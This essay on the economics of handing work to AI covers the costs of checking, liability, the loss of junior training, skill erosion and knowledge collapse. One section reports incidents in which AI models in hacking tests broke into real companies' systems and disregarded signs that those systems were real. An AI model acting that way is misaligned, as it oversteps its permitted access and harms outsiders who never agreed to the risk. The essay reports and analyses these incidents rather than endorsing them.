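Suppose using AI saves a firm 50 on a task, and a check that catches every error costs 20. Without the check, there is a 1% chance of an error that does 10,000 of harm, an average of 100 per task. The firm bears a tenth of the harm, and outsiders bear the rest.

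| | Gain to the firm | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the worker | 0 | 0 |
| Use AI and check it | +30 | +30 |
| Use AI without checking | +40 | −50 |

The firm uses the AI without checking its work, because checking costs 20 and saves the firm only 10. If checking cost 60, keeping the worker would be best for society, but the firm would still choose unchecked AI. Unlike the worker's choice in Gans's model, the firm's choice is over-delegation by society's benchmark, and it doesn't require the firm to make a mistake.

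Whether the claim of Catalini and colleagues is right therefore depends on how much of the harm falls on others, which differs greatly between uses. A company that lets AI write its internal reports bears most of the harm from errors itself, but if it lets an agent act on the internet, much of the harm may fall on others.

Checking may also get easier. Catalini and colleagues note that people can safely use AI to find a mathematical proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. AI could also check other AI, but they warn that the checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks. Suppose an AI makes errors in 10% of tasks. A checker that misses a tenth of them lets errors through in 1% of tasks, but one that misses 80% lets them through in 8%. The firm may feel equally safe with either checker. Catalini and colleagues assume that the overlap in blind spots is large,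 but they don't measure it. It should be smaller if the checker works very differently from the system it checks.

### AI agents that entered other companies' systems

In 2026, several AI developers found that their models had broken into real companies' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July and September. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real, though it found no attempt to hide their actions. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents.

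The companies whose systems the models entered had no part in the tests and could not refuse the risk. The developers would have learned what their models could do, while outsiders bore part of the harm from the poor safeguards. In this respect the incidents resemble the factory that pollutes a river.

They are weaker evidence that the developers had made a selfish calculation. Connecting a test to the internet was a mistake that the developers had their own reasons to avoid, including their reputations. But accident and selfish calculation can both be part of the explanation. A developer that bears only part of the harm from an accident has less reason to pay for a second barrier or an independent inspection, so it will have more accidents even if it wants none. To tell whether the developers had spent too little on safeguards, one would need to know what better safeguards would have cost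 and how much harm they would have prevented.

### How far would liability help?

The most direct remedy is to make firms pay for the harm. In the last table, the firm starts to check once it bears more than 20% of the harm, because skipping the check then costs it more than 20. If the check costs 60, the firm has to bear more than half before it keeps the worker. Partial liability can therefore change the decision if it is high enough. Catalini and colleagues also treat liability as something that raises the amount firms are willing to spend on checks.

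Even when the law requires firms to pay for all the harm they cause, they may pay for much less. A start-up with assets of 1,000 that causes harm of 10,000 can pay for at most a tenth of it. A large firm also pays for only about a tenth if victims can trace just one in ten of its errors back to it. Courts could make the large firm pay ten times the harm in the cases that are traced, but this doesn't work for the start-up, which has no more money to take.

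Victims also have to think a claim is worth the trouble. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about a fare and awarded the passenger about C$812, including interest and fees. Most customers wouldn't go to a tribunal for that amount, so a company could give thousands of people bad advice and compensate only a few of them.

Compulsory insurance could help with firms that have too little money to cover their AI's errors. An insurer would charge the start-up at least 100 a task if it didn't check its AI and much less if it did, so checking would save the firm money. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm really checks and can estimate how often the AI fails. If the insurer charges everyone the same, the firm has even less reason to check, because the insurer now pays for the errors. Catalini and colleagues therefore want standard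 reports of incidents and records of what AI agents do. They also expect high-quality checking to end up with a few large firms that can afford to insure the results, which could make checking expensive.

Liability can also lead companies to add human checks that catch few errors. If a court asks only whether a person approved the AI's decision, a company can comply most cheaply by employing someone who approves hundreds a day. Mitchell and colleagues object that companies already ask users to review AI's work without giving them the means to do it well. A court or insurer would have to ask what share of errors the checker catches, which could be measured by planting known errors in the work.

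A firm's checking also benefits other firms. When one firm finds a new kind of failure or builds a better tool for spotting it, its competitors can often use what it has learned. Even a firm that pays for all the harm it causes will spend too little on checking, because it doesn't count what others gain. This is a reason for governments to fund research on checking as well as impose liability.

Finally, liability can also lead firms to delegate too little to AI. Suppose an AI causes harm in one case in 200 and a worker in one case in 100. If a firm has to pay for all the harm the AI causes, but for harm the worker causes only when she was careless, it may keep the worker even though the AI is safer. To avoid this, the law would have to treat the same harm alike, whether a person or an AI caused it.

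## Does automating junior work reduce the supply of future experts?

Checking AI's work requires experts, and most of them learned by doing junior work that AI can now do. If firms respond by hiring fewer juniors, in ten or twenty years there may be too few experts to supervise AI and do the work it can't.

### How juniors paid for their training

The economist Gary Becker explained in the 1960s why firms are reluctant to teach general skills, meaning skills that other employers also want. Suppose a law firm trains a new lawyer using partners' time worth 30, and her work is then worth 100 a year. The firm could try to recover the 30 by paying her only 70 the next year, but a rival would offer her more. Becker argued that trainees therefore pay for their own training by accepting low wages while they learn. If her routine work is worth 70 in the first year, the firm can pay her 40 and keep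 30 to cover her training.

In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano writes that large law firms can bill clients $400–600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract reviews, so she brings in money while she learns.

Now suppose AI can review the contracts for 10. Her routine work is then worth only 10 to the firm, so to cover the cost of training her, it would have to charge her 20 to work there. Few graduates have that much money, and a bank can't repossess what she has learned if she doesn't repay a loan.

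### When is a trainee still worth hiring?

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model a junior who has no savings and works for a senior in exchange for training. Work that AI does almost for free no longer earns the junior any training. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Luis Rayo says that "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing". But AI may also increase how much someone can produce once fully trained.

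Their main result is that training is at least as profitable for the senior as it was before AI if a fully trained person produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to do better than AI.

A simplified version shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a fully trained lawyer produces 100 a year, the interest rate is 10%, and a trainee works unpaid but can leave whenever she likes. If the firm taught her everything at once, she would leave the next day. It therefore has to hold back enough knowledge to make her stay. With *n* years of training left, she stays as long as she could produce no more than

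100 × *e*^(−0.1*n*)

a year by leaving now. A longer apprenticeship gives the firm more years of free work, but from someone who has to start with less knowledge. The firm gains most from ten years, with a trainee who at first produces 100/*e*, or about 37 a year.

The table shows what happens when AI arrives. The firm's gain is the value today of everything the trainee produces for it.

| AI replaces anyone who produces less than | A trained lawyer produces | Length of training | Firm's gain |
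|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 100 | 10 years | 368 |
| 30 | 100 | 10 years | 368 |
| 50 | 100 | 6.9 years | 347 |
| 80 | 100 | 2.2 years | 179 |
| 80 | 240 | 10 years | 883 |

In the second row, AI makes no difference because the trainee already starts above its level. In the third and fourth, the firm has to teach her more before her work is useful, which leaves it less knowledge to offer in exchange for that work. If it costs 200 to recruit a trainee and get her started, the firm stops hiring in the fourth row. In the last row, AI has made trained lawyers so productive that training is worth far more than before.

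A ratio below *e* isn't always harmful. If AI replaces anyone who produces less than 80 and a trained lawyer produces 160, the ratio is only 2, but the firm gains 555. The junior also benefits from shorter training, as long as someone still offers it.

### Learning from worse teachers

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, asks what happens to the whole economy when each generation learns from the one before. In the model, every expert needs several novices to do routine tasks, and each novice ends up exactly as skilled as the expert they worked for. Knowledge spreads because the best experts train more than one successor each. If *n* is the number of novices per working expert, and *θ* measures how far the best experts are ahead of the rest, output eventually grows from one generation to the next by a factor of

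*n*^*θ*

With Ide's illustrative values of 1.7 for *n* and 0.5 for *θ*, each generation produces 30% more than the last. If machines take over more of the routine tasks and *n* falls to 1.5, the increase is 22%.

Every novice still finds a job in this model. But when the best experts need fewer novices, more novices have to learn from weaker experts and so become weaker experts themselves. The formula implies that progress does not cause this harm when machines get better at tasks they already do, which raises output without changing *n*, or when it creates new routine tasks for novices, which raises *n*.

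Novices would pay for a place with a top expert, but they have no money and their wages can't fall below zero. The best experts use the machine even when novices work for free, because it makes the experts much more productive. Automation can therefore exceed the socially optimal level, since the expert doesn't count everything the novice would have gained.

Ide estimated the loss in an August 2025 draft, assuming that people spend 20 years as novices and 20 as experts, and that about two-thirds of economic growth comes from passing on experience. Automating 5% of entry-level tasks would lower yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% would lower it by 0.35. With 30% automated, output would be about 7% higher after ten years than without AI, but almost 20% lower after a century. Ide said this was not a forecast, because it leaves out new junior jobs and any discoveries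 AI might help people make. The abstract of the 2026 revision no longer includes the estimate.

There is better evidence that juniors learn from working beside experienced people. Ide cites a 2026 study by Emanuel and colleagues, which examined engineers at a large company that closed offices and later called people back. Younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. They were also more likely to leave for better jobs, and this is the problem Becker described, in which a company trains workers and other employers get the benefit.

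### When one worker's pay cut isn't enough

Catalini and colleagues call the broken link between junior work and later expertise the "missing junior loop". They worry mainly about the supply of people who can check AI. If people learn to do this through routine work, automating that work reduces the number of future checkers just as firms need more of them. Today's experts may make the shortage worse by writing down what they know to train AI systems, which then compete with them.

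In Becker's account, a trainee can at least try to buy training by accepting a lower wage. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this fails even if she can afford the pay cut. Suppose a firm has 50 junior analysts and could save 100 by automating part of their work. Each analyst would lose experience worth 5 to her later career, or 250 in total, so society would be better off if the firm didn't automate. If one analyst offers to take a pay cut of 5, the firm still gains by automating. A cut of 3 for everyone would make automation unprofitable, but each analyst would rather let the other 49 take it, since she would learn just as much. The firm ignores the lost experience too, because its analysts can take their skills to any other firm in the industry.

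A firm could get around this problem by advertising unusually good training, paying all its recruits less and not automating the work they learn from. The model excludes this option because it assumes that everyone learns at the same rate, which depends on how much work the whole industry leaves to people.

When people learn a lot on the job, the model's economy can settle into one of two states. In the good state, juniors do many tasks, become skilled managers and then create new tasks for the next juniors. In the bad state, firms automate most junior work, and people become managers who know little and create few new tasks. Cheaper AI makes the good state better and the bad state worse. Profits are almost the same in both, so firms have little reason to prefer the good one. Juniors' pay is also a misleading guide. It is higher in the bad state because people leave junior jobs sooner, so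 firms have fewer juniors to hire.

Afrouzi and colleagues recommend taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidising the creation of new ones at the same rate. A general tax on AI could backfire because managers also use AI to create tasks. The researchers chose their simulation numbers to illustrate the model, so we can't infer from them which state the US is in or heading for.

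### What has happened to junior hiring

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at the same group of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with and divided them into five groups, from least to most exposed.

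Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4%.

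Employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell because firms hired fewer of them. Those already in these jobs were no more likely to leave or lose them than before. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or grew where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a similar pattern in a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the growth trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. The report's researchers say that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". The 1.5 million figure covers all ages and assumes that the old trend would have continued, so it is weaker evidence about juniors than the payroll data. The report also found that in industries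 that use a lot of AI, the share of job adverts for entry-level positions was 3% to 8% below its recent average. This is a small change, since a 5% drop would lower a share of 20% to 19%.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first and earned 13% less, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. In *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, Palmer (2026) reports that some graduates, especially in computer science, face a job market as hard as in a major recession.

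### Is AI the cause?

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Many companies had also overhired during the pandemic. A company that wants fewer staff can stop recruiting, which hurts young people most because they are looking for a first job. Several studies, including one by Iscenko and Curto Millet, find that jobs more and less exposed to AI had already started to diverge before ChatGPT.

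Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other ways. The table shows how much further the employment of 22–25-year-olds fell in the most exposed group than in the least exposed, at firms with data going back to 2018.

| Comparing occupations with similar | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| (no adjustment) | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
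| Amounts of remote work | 15.2 |
| Shares of college graduates | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept growing long after rates peaked. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a February reply to critics, makes a similar case. Earlier over-hiring doesn't explain the gap well either. Relative to other young workers, those in exposed jobs had already fallen back to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and they have since dropped below it.

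Differences in education are a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap, and the remainder is not statistically significant at the usual level. Graduates in general may be doing worse for some reason other than AI. But AI may also be hurting graduates because it is good at what people learn at university, and then this comparison would hide part of its effect. There is a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which supports the second explanation.

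The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to show that AI caused it. I would be surprised if AI had nothing to do with it, given which jobs and ages are affected, but AI probably accounts for only part of the 19%.

### Would fewer juniors mean too few experts?

Researchers have measured the fall in junior hiring, but the shortage of experts is still a prediction. Someone who was 22 when ChatGPT came out is now 26, so a shortage of people with fifteen years' experience couldn't have appeared yet.

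Many firms also hired more juniors than they needed as future experts, because they wanted people to do routine work. Suppose a law firm needs one new partner a year and hires five juniors, four of whom eventually leave. If AI does the routine work, the firm could hire two and still get its partner, though it would have fewer people to choose from. The loss would fall mainly on the companies, courts and smaller firms that used to hire the partly trained juniors who left.

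The economy may need fewer experts too, so a shortage will follow only if the number of experts falls faster than the need for them. If AI lets each law partner do twice as much and clients don't want more legal work, firms will need only half as many partners. Ide thinks AI is unlikely to make today's experience completely worthless, but AI has improved so quickly that nobody can say with much confidence which skills will be scarce in 2040.

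Juniors could accept lower pay to keep their places, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that base pay in exposed jobs has hardly adjusted so far. In the law firm example, even a wage of zero wouldn't be low enough. Juniors could instead borrow, as students already do to pay for general skills at university. Kellogg Insight mentions government loans and grants, as well as contracts that keep trainees at lower pay for some years after their training. Lenders would find an apprenticeship harder to judge than a degree, because outsiders can't easily see what a trainee has learned.

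AI might also replace some of the lost experience. Catalini and colleagues expect people to practise on simulated cases, which could give a trainee more experience of difficult negotiations in a month than a junior used to get in a year. This should work best where the simulation can show whether the trainee did well. Ide finds that AI assistants can help people who missed out on early training, but also give juniors less reason to learn for themselves. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, people assigned to use AI learned less than those who worked without it.

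If firms expected a shortage of experts, they could profit by training people now and employing them when experts become expensive. But rivals could hire those people away, so each firm would rather leave the training to others.

### Jason Furman's first job

Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, had a junior job there in the 1990s. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimates that AI could now do 95% of that job if senior economists directed it. The work was mostly short analyses, memos, forecasts and draft speeches. The other 5% was looking after the economist Joseph Stiglitz on trips.

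Furman doesn't think AI could do the chair's job, which is mostly meetings, briefing the president and testifying to Congress. He attributes this to the kind of work, not to seniority or talent. Juniors at the National Economic Council, another White House office, spend much of their time running meetings and building coalitions, so they are probably safer from automation than some senior economists at his old office. If he is right, some future experts may learn their trade in jobs like those.

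Furman says he would choose today's AI over 20 of the council's staff, "somewhat regretfully and sadly", but that he wouldn't be the person he is today without his first job there and the mentoring he got from Stiglitz and Janet Yellen. Many of the council's juniors go on to doctoral programmes, so universities and later employers get much of the benefit of training them. A chair who has to produce this year's reports has little reason to train them. The government as a whole has more reason to, since it will need people who can brief the president in twenty years.

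## Do people lose judgment as they hand over decisions?

Furman learned his trade in a junior job that AI could now mostly do. People who have learned a trade may also lose some of their skill if AI takes over part of their work. In his 2021 essay *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu argues that practice at one kind of decision makes people better at others. Economists call this an economy of scope, meaning that doing two things together is better or cheaper than doing them separately. People may therefore get worse at hard decisions if AI makes the easy ones for them.

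### What easy cases teach

Suppose a loan officer decides 1,000 applications a year, of which 900 are easy. AI decides the easy ones just as well and saves the bank $20 on each, or $18,000 a year. On the 100 hard ones, a right decision is worth $5,000 more than a wrong one, and the officer gets 90 right. The easy cases remind her what a healthy business looks like, and without them she gets only 85 right. That costs the bank $25,000, leaving it $7,000 worse off after the savings. If she still got 87 right, the bank would be $3,000 better off.

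The bank bears this loss itself, so if it foresaw the loss, it would leave her enough easy cases to stay in practice. It would probably foresee the loss if it regularly tested its officers on hard cases and soon learned the right answers. But if it only compared the AI with the officer on easy cases, it would find no problem. The savings also arrive in the first year, while a bad loan may take several years to fail. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) summarises a 2026 model by Bondi and Johnson in which standard productivity measures can overstate AI's long-term benefits because they don't fully count changes in workers' skills.

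The officer may notice sooner that she is out of practice, and she has reason to care because her future pay depends on her skill. But handing over cases saves her effort today. If she is likely to move to another bank, her employer also has less reason to keep her in practice, much as firms hesitate to train people who may leave. The bank may then delegate more than is best for society, even if it foresees all the consequences.

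*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) treats keeping workers involved as an investment, which lowers output now and preserves skill for later. Workers learn both from the AI's output and from taking over when it fails. In the model, a worker below a benchmark level of skill neither improves nor declines when her involvement, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals

*g* / (*g* + *l* × *f*)

where *g* is how fast unused skill fades, *l* is how fast she learns and *f* is how often the AI fails. If *g* and *l* are equal, she needs an involvement of 0.83 when the AI fails 20% of the time and 0.98 when it fails 2% of the time. A better AI therefore makes it more expensive to keep people in practice, though the firm also needs them less often.

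A firm that gets this wrong may find it hard to go back. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who copy their more successful peers and lose skill as they rely on AI. A period of low prices can leave them dependent on AI even after prices return to their old level, because they can no longer do the work as well themselves.

### Two studies of colonoscopy

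In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before and after the centres introduced such a system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the share of procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

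The study wasn't randomised, so different patients or the time of year could explain some of the change. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the change.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

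| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, they were not clearly better or worse than before, once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is imprecise enough to be consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, and the Polish estimate is consistent with a fall of less than 2 percentage points. The AI also didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have relied on it much. Neither study tests Acemoglu's argument directly, because both measure the same task with and without AI. To test it, researchers would have to give AI the easy cases and see whether people got worse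 at the hard ones.

### Learning with AI at hand

Experiments on people learning something new come closer. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. That half didn't finish the tasks significantly faster, and they scored 4.15 points lower than the others (0.74 standard deviations) on a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI.

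The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. This gives some support for economies of scope, since people who let AI write code may be less able to check it.

How people used the AI seemed to matter a lot. The four who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, but scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two who generated the code and then asked questions until they understood it scored 86%. These groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who scored well might have done so anyway.

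*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger randomised experiments, with 1,222 people in all. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5 and then three more without it. Those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for the rest. But this experiment excluded people who had solved too few of the first 12, which removed weak participants from the group without AI and kept some in the other group who had passed with AI's help. The second experiment tested everyone beforehand instead, and the gap was smaller. Those who had used AI solved 71%, compared with 77% for the rest, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations.

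Performance still fell after about ten minutes with AI, though people may not have lost skill. Liu and colleagues took the AI away without warning and paid people the same however many answers they got right, so some may have stopped trying. People who had asked the AI for answers did worst, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people who had worked without AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People used AI more when it was cheaper to ask, and those who asked did worse once they lost access.

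Evidence over longer periods is scarcer. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users improved more slowly if their practice looked more AI-assisted, but users on the rosters of elite competitions did not. Those competitions forbid AI, which gives contestants a strong reason to learn from it instead of letting it do the work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes from studies like these that AI can lower people's unassisted ability or leave it unchanged, depending on how they use it, and that nobody has yet shown it eroding learning on a large scale.

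### From private effort to shared knowledge

A person who stops learning may be making a good choice for herself and still leave others worse off. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this. A good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowing the case is useless without the general knowledge to interpret it.

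Effort produces both kinds of knowledge. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own system, and if she explains the fix on a public forum, she also adds a little to what all programmers know. She does this work to fix her own system, because her contribution to general knowledge is too small to benefit her. That contribution is a positive externality.

The AI in the model gives advice on the particular case. If it tells her how to fix her system, she has less reason to investigate, and if she doesn't investigate, she adds nothing to shared knowledge.

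Shared knowledge also goes out of date. If *X* measures how precise it is now, *c* is what people add and *d* is how much the world changes, its precision in the next period, *X*′, satisfies

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *c*) + *d*

Suppose *d* is 0.1. Contributions of 5 are then just enough to keep *X* at 5. If AI leads people to contribute only 3, *X* falls to 4.4 in the next period. It would settle at about 4.2 if contributions stayed at 3, but they keep falling, because people who know less in general gain less from studying their own case and so make even less effort. Knowledge then falls further.

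Whether this ends in collapse depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward, and the dividing line is an elasticity of 4. When knowledge is already low, halving it cuts the contributions needed to maintain it to a quarter. If the elasticity is 2, people's effort falls only by half, so they contribute more than is needed and knowledge recovers. If the elasticity is 6, their effort falls to an eighth, which is too little to maintain knowledge, so it keeps shrinking.

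Below that line, better advice reduces shared knowledge but doesn't destroy it. Above it, a community keeps learning only if it starts with enough shared knowledge. If it starts below a tipping point, it loses all of it. More accurate AI raises the tipping point and lowers the amount of knowledge that a healthy community sustains. Once AI is accurate enough, these two levels meet, and shared knowledge vanishes however much the community started with.

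### Why better advice can make people worse off

Suppose a doctor's decision is worth 100 if she gets both the medicine and the patient's details right, and nothing otherwise. These numbers are only for illustration:

| | Gets the medicine right | Gets the details right | Cost of effort | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 90% | 60% | 5 | 49 |
| Fairly accurate AI | 85% | 80% | 3 | 65 |
| Very accurate AI | 50% | 98% | 1 | 48 |

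At first, better advice on the details outweighs the loss of general knowledge. Later, the advice has little room left to improve, and the loss grows. Yet no doctor in the last row would give up the AI, because she would get 25 if she ignored it and worked as hard as doctors did before. The harm comes from the effort that earlier doctors didn't make, so doctors delegate too much by society's benchmark even though none of them makes a mistake.

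Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a regulator make the AI's advice less precise. If knowledge is already below the tipping point, the regulator would first suppress the advice completely until people had rebuilt their knowledge. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes this step as a temporary moratorium. The regulator would then permanently cap the AI's precision at the best level.

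The case for the moratorium leaves out the benefits people would lose while it lasts. The model compares policies by average welfare over the very long run, so even decades without useful AI don't affect the result. The cap would also be risky. By the model's formulas, where collapse is possible and the community is very large, the best precision is more than 80% of the level that causes collapse, so a regulator that set the cap 25% too high would cause the collapse it was trying to prevent.

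Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, add that no company wants to make its product worse and that a limit would need international agreement. They prefer the model's other remedy, pooling human knowledge better through forums, professional networks and open archives. In the model, this always raises welfare. Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, thinks better pooling would require public institutions that reward checking and sharing, because markets pay mostly for private predictions.

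AI could do some of the pooling, but only in some forms. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find that systems trained on local or specialised data improve learning, and that replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing.

### Grandmothers and other objections

Everyone in the model is alike and lives for one period. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that this leaves out older experts whose main activity is passing on knowledge. They work for the sake of their apprentices or their reputation, so AI advice doesn't remove their reason to make an effort. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in many societies help raise and teach children long after having their own.

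A few such people could make a large difference. In the example above, if everyone else stopped learning and a small group still contributed 0.1, a fiftieth of the original amount, knowledge (*X*) would settle at about 0.95, almost a fifth of its original level, instead of vanishing. The weakness in this objection is that today's older experts were once juniors, so if too few people learn now, there will be fewer older experts in forty years.

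AI may also produce general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi point to AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. AI can also help people turn a private solution into something others can use, such as a published case report. Acemoglu and colleagues consider AI that adds a fixed amount of knowledge, and find that shared knowledge no longer disappears but still falls as AI's advice improves. But if better AI adds more knowledge, as seems likely in mathematics, where computers can check its proofs, shared knowledge could grow even while people learn less.

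The model also assumes that a person makes the final decision and needs general knowledge to use the advice. If an AI with enough general knowledge made the whole decision, the person's ignorance would matter mainly when someone had to check the result or choose the goal.

Finally, nobody has measured the elasticity that collapse depends on. A value above 4 is high compared with the 0.7 that the tax model in the second section uses for labour, though people can cut back on learning one subject much more easily than on working. Doctors and lawyers have to train regardless of what AI can do, so their effort probably responds less than the effort of someone learning to manage her own savings.

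The best evidence on shared knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT came out, relative to similar sites where people had less access to it or less use for it. This fits the model, but programmers may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company sites. Many of the missing questions may also have had public answers already, in which case little knowledge was lost. To tell how much was lost, researchers would have to check whether new problems, which AI can't yet solve from old answers, still get public solutions.

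## Do people delegate to machines to escape blame?

People hand decisions to AI to save effort or money, and they may also do it to avoid blame. Firms already pay people to take blame for them. A company in trouble, for example, can hire an interim executive to make unpopular cuts and then leave. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) quotes a consultancy's advertisement, which said the permanent leaders could then take over "untainted by any residual negative feelings".

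### Letting someone else be unfair

Economists study this with dictator games, in which one player divides some money and the others have to accept the result. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) had people play repeatedly, either dividing the money themselves or hiring an agent to do it. Recipients got much less when agents decided, often almost nothing.

Bartling and Fischbacher added punishment. In groups of four, one player (the chooser) could give everyone 5 points, or give herself and a partner 9 each and two receivers 1 each. Or she could let the partner choose, who gained just as much from the unfair split. One of the receivers could then spend a point to take away up to 7 points from the others. In another version, the chooser could delegate to a computerised die, which everyone knew had a 40% chance of picking the unfair split. The table shows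 how many points receivers took away on average after an unfair split.

| Who picked the unfair split | Taken from the chooser | Taken from the partner |
|---|---|---|
| The chooser, who could have delegated to the partner | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The partner | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The chooser, who could have delegated to the die | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| The die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to the partner cut the chooser's punishment by 69%, and choosers took advantage of this. Only 17% delegated when receivers couldn't punish anyone, compared with 56% when they could. Delegating also earned choosers the most after punishment, an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for picking the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one.

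The receivers were hardly worse off, though. When punishment was possible, 39% of groups ended up with the unfair split if the chooser could delegate, and 38% if she couldn't. Many partners picked the fair split, and the chooser couldn't replace them with someone greedier.

Delegating to the die reduced the punishment by only about 36%. Bartling and Fischbacher explain this by assuming that receivers blame each person for how much they raised the probability of the unfair split, and that a die can't be responsible. If people see an AI as more like a human partner than a die, delegating to it should protect the delegator better than the die did.

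An intermediary doesn't need much real power to attract blame. Oexl and Grossman (2013) found in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* that people who delegated a decision escaped some punishment even when the intermediary could pick only between two unfair splits of money. But having someone else announce the decision isn't enough to shift the blame. Garofalo and Rott found in *Shifting blame?* that receivers punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more when a spokesperson delivered the bad news, because of how the spokespeople delivered it.

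### Avoiding guilt

People may also delegate to spare their consciences. In Kandul and Kirchkamp's *Do I care if others lie?* (2016), two senders knew which of five boxes held a prize for a third player, the receiver. Each sender wrote a message telling the receiver which box to open, and could ask for the other sender's message to be sent instead. The receiver couldn't punish either sender.

When the senders could win their own prize only by lying, 31% delegated. When they lost nothing by being honest, 10% did. In the rounds where lying was the only way to win, 47% of senders who had written an honest message delegated, compared with 27% of those who had written a lie. This makes sense, because 79% of the messages in those rounds were lies. An honest sender who delegated would probably win the prize without lying, while a liar who delegated risked getting an honest partner.

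### Paying for a machine that decides no better

Delegation can be attractive because it reduces guilt and blame, even if it improves nothing else. Suppose a manager could gain 10 by selling a customer an unsuitable insurance policy that leaves the customer 30 worse off. She would give up 8 to avoid the guilt and another 5 to avoid the blame she expects. Together these exceed her gain, so she doesn't sell the policy. Guilt and blame deter her as a Pigouvian tax of 13 would, although the harm to the customer is 30.

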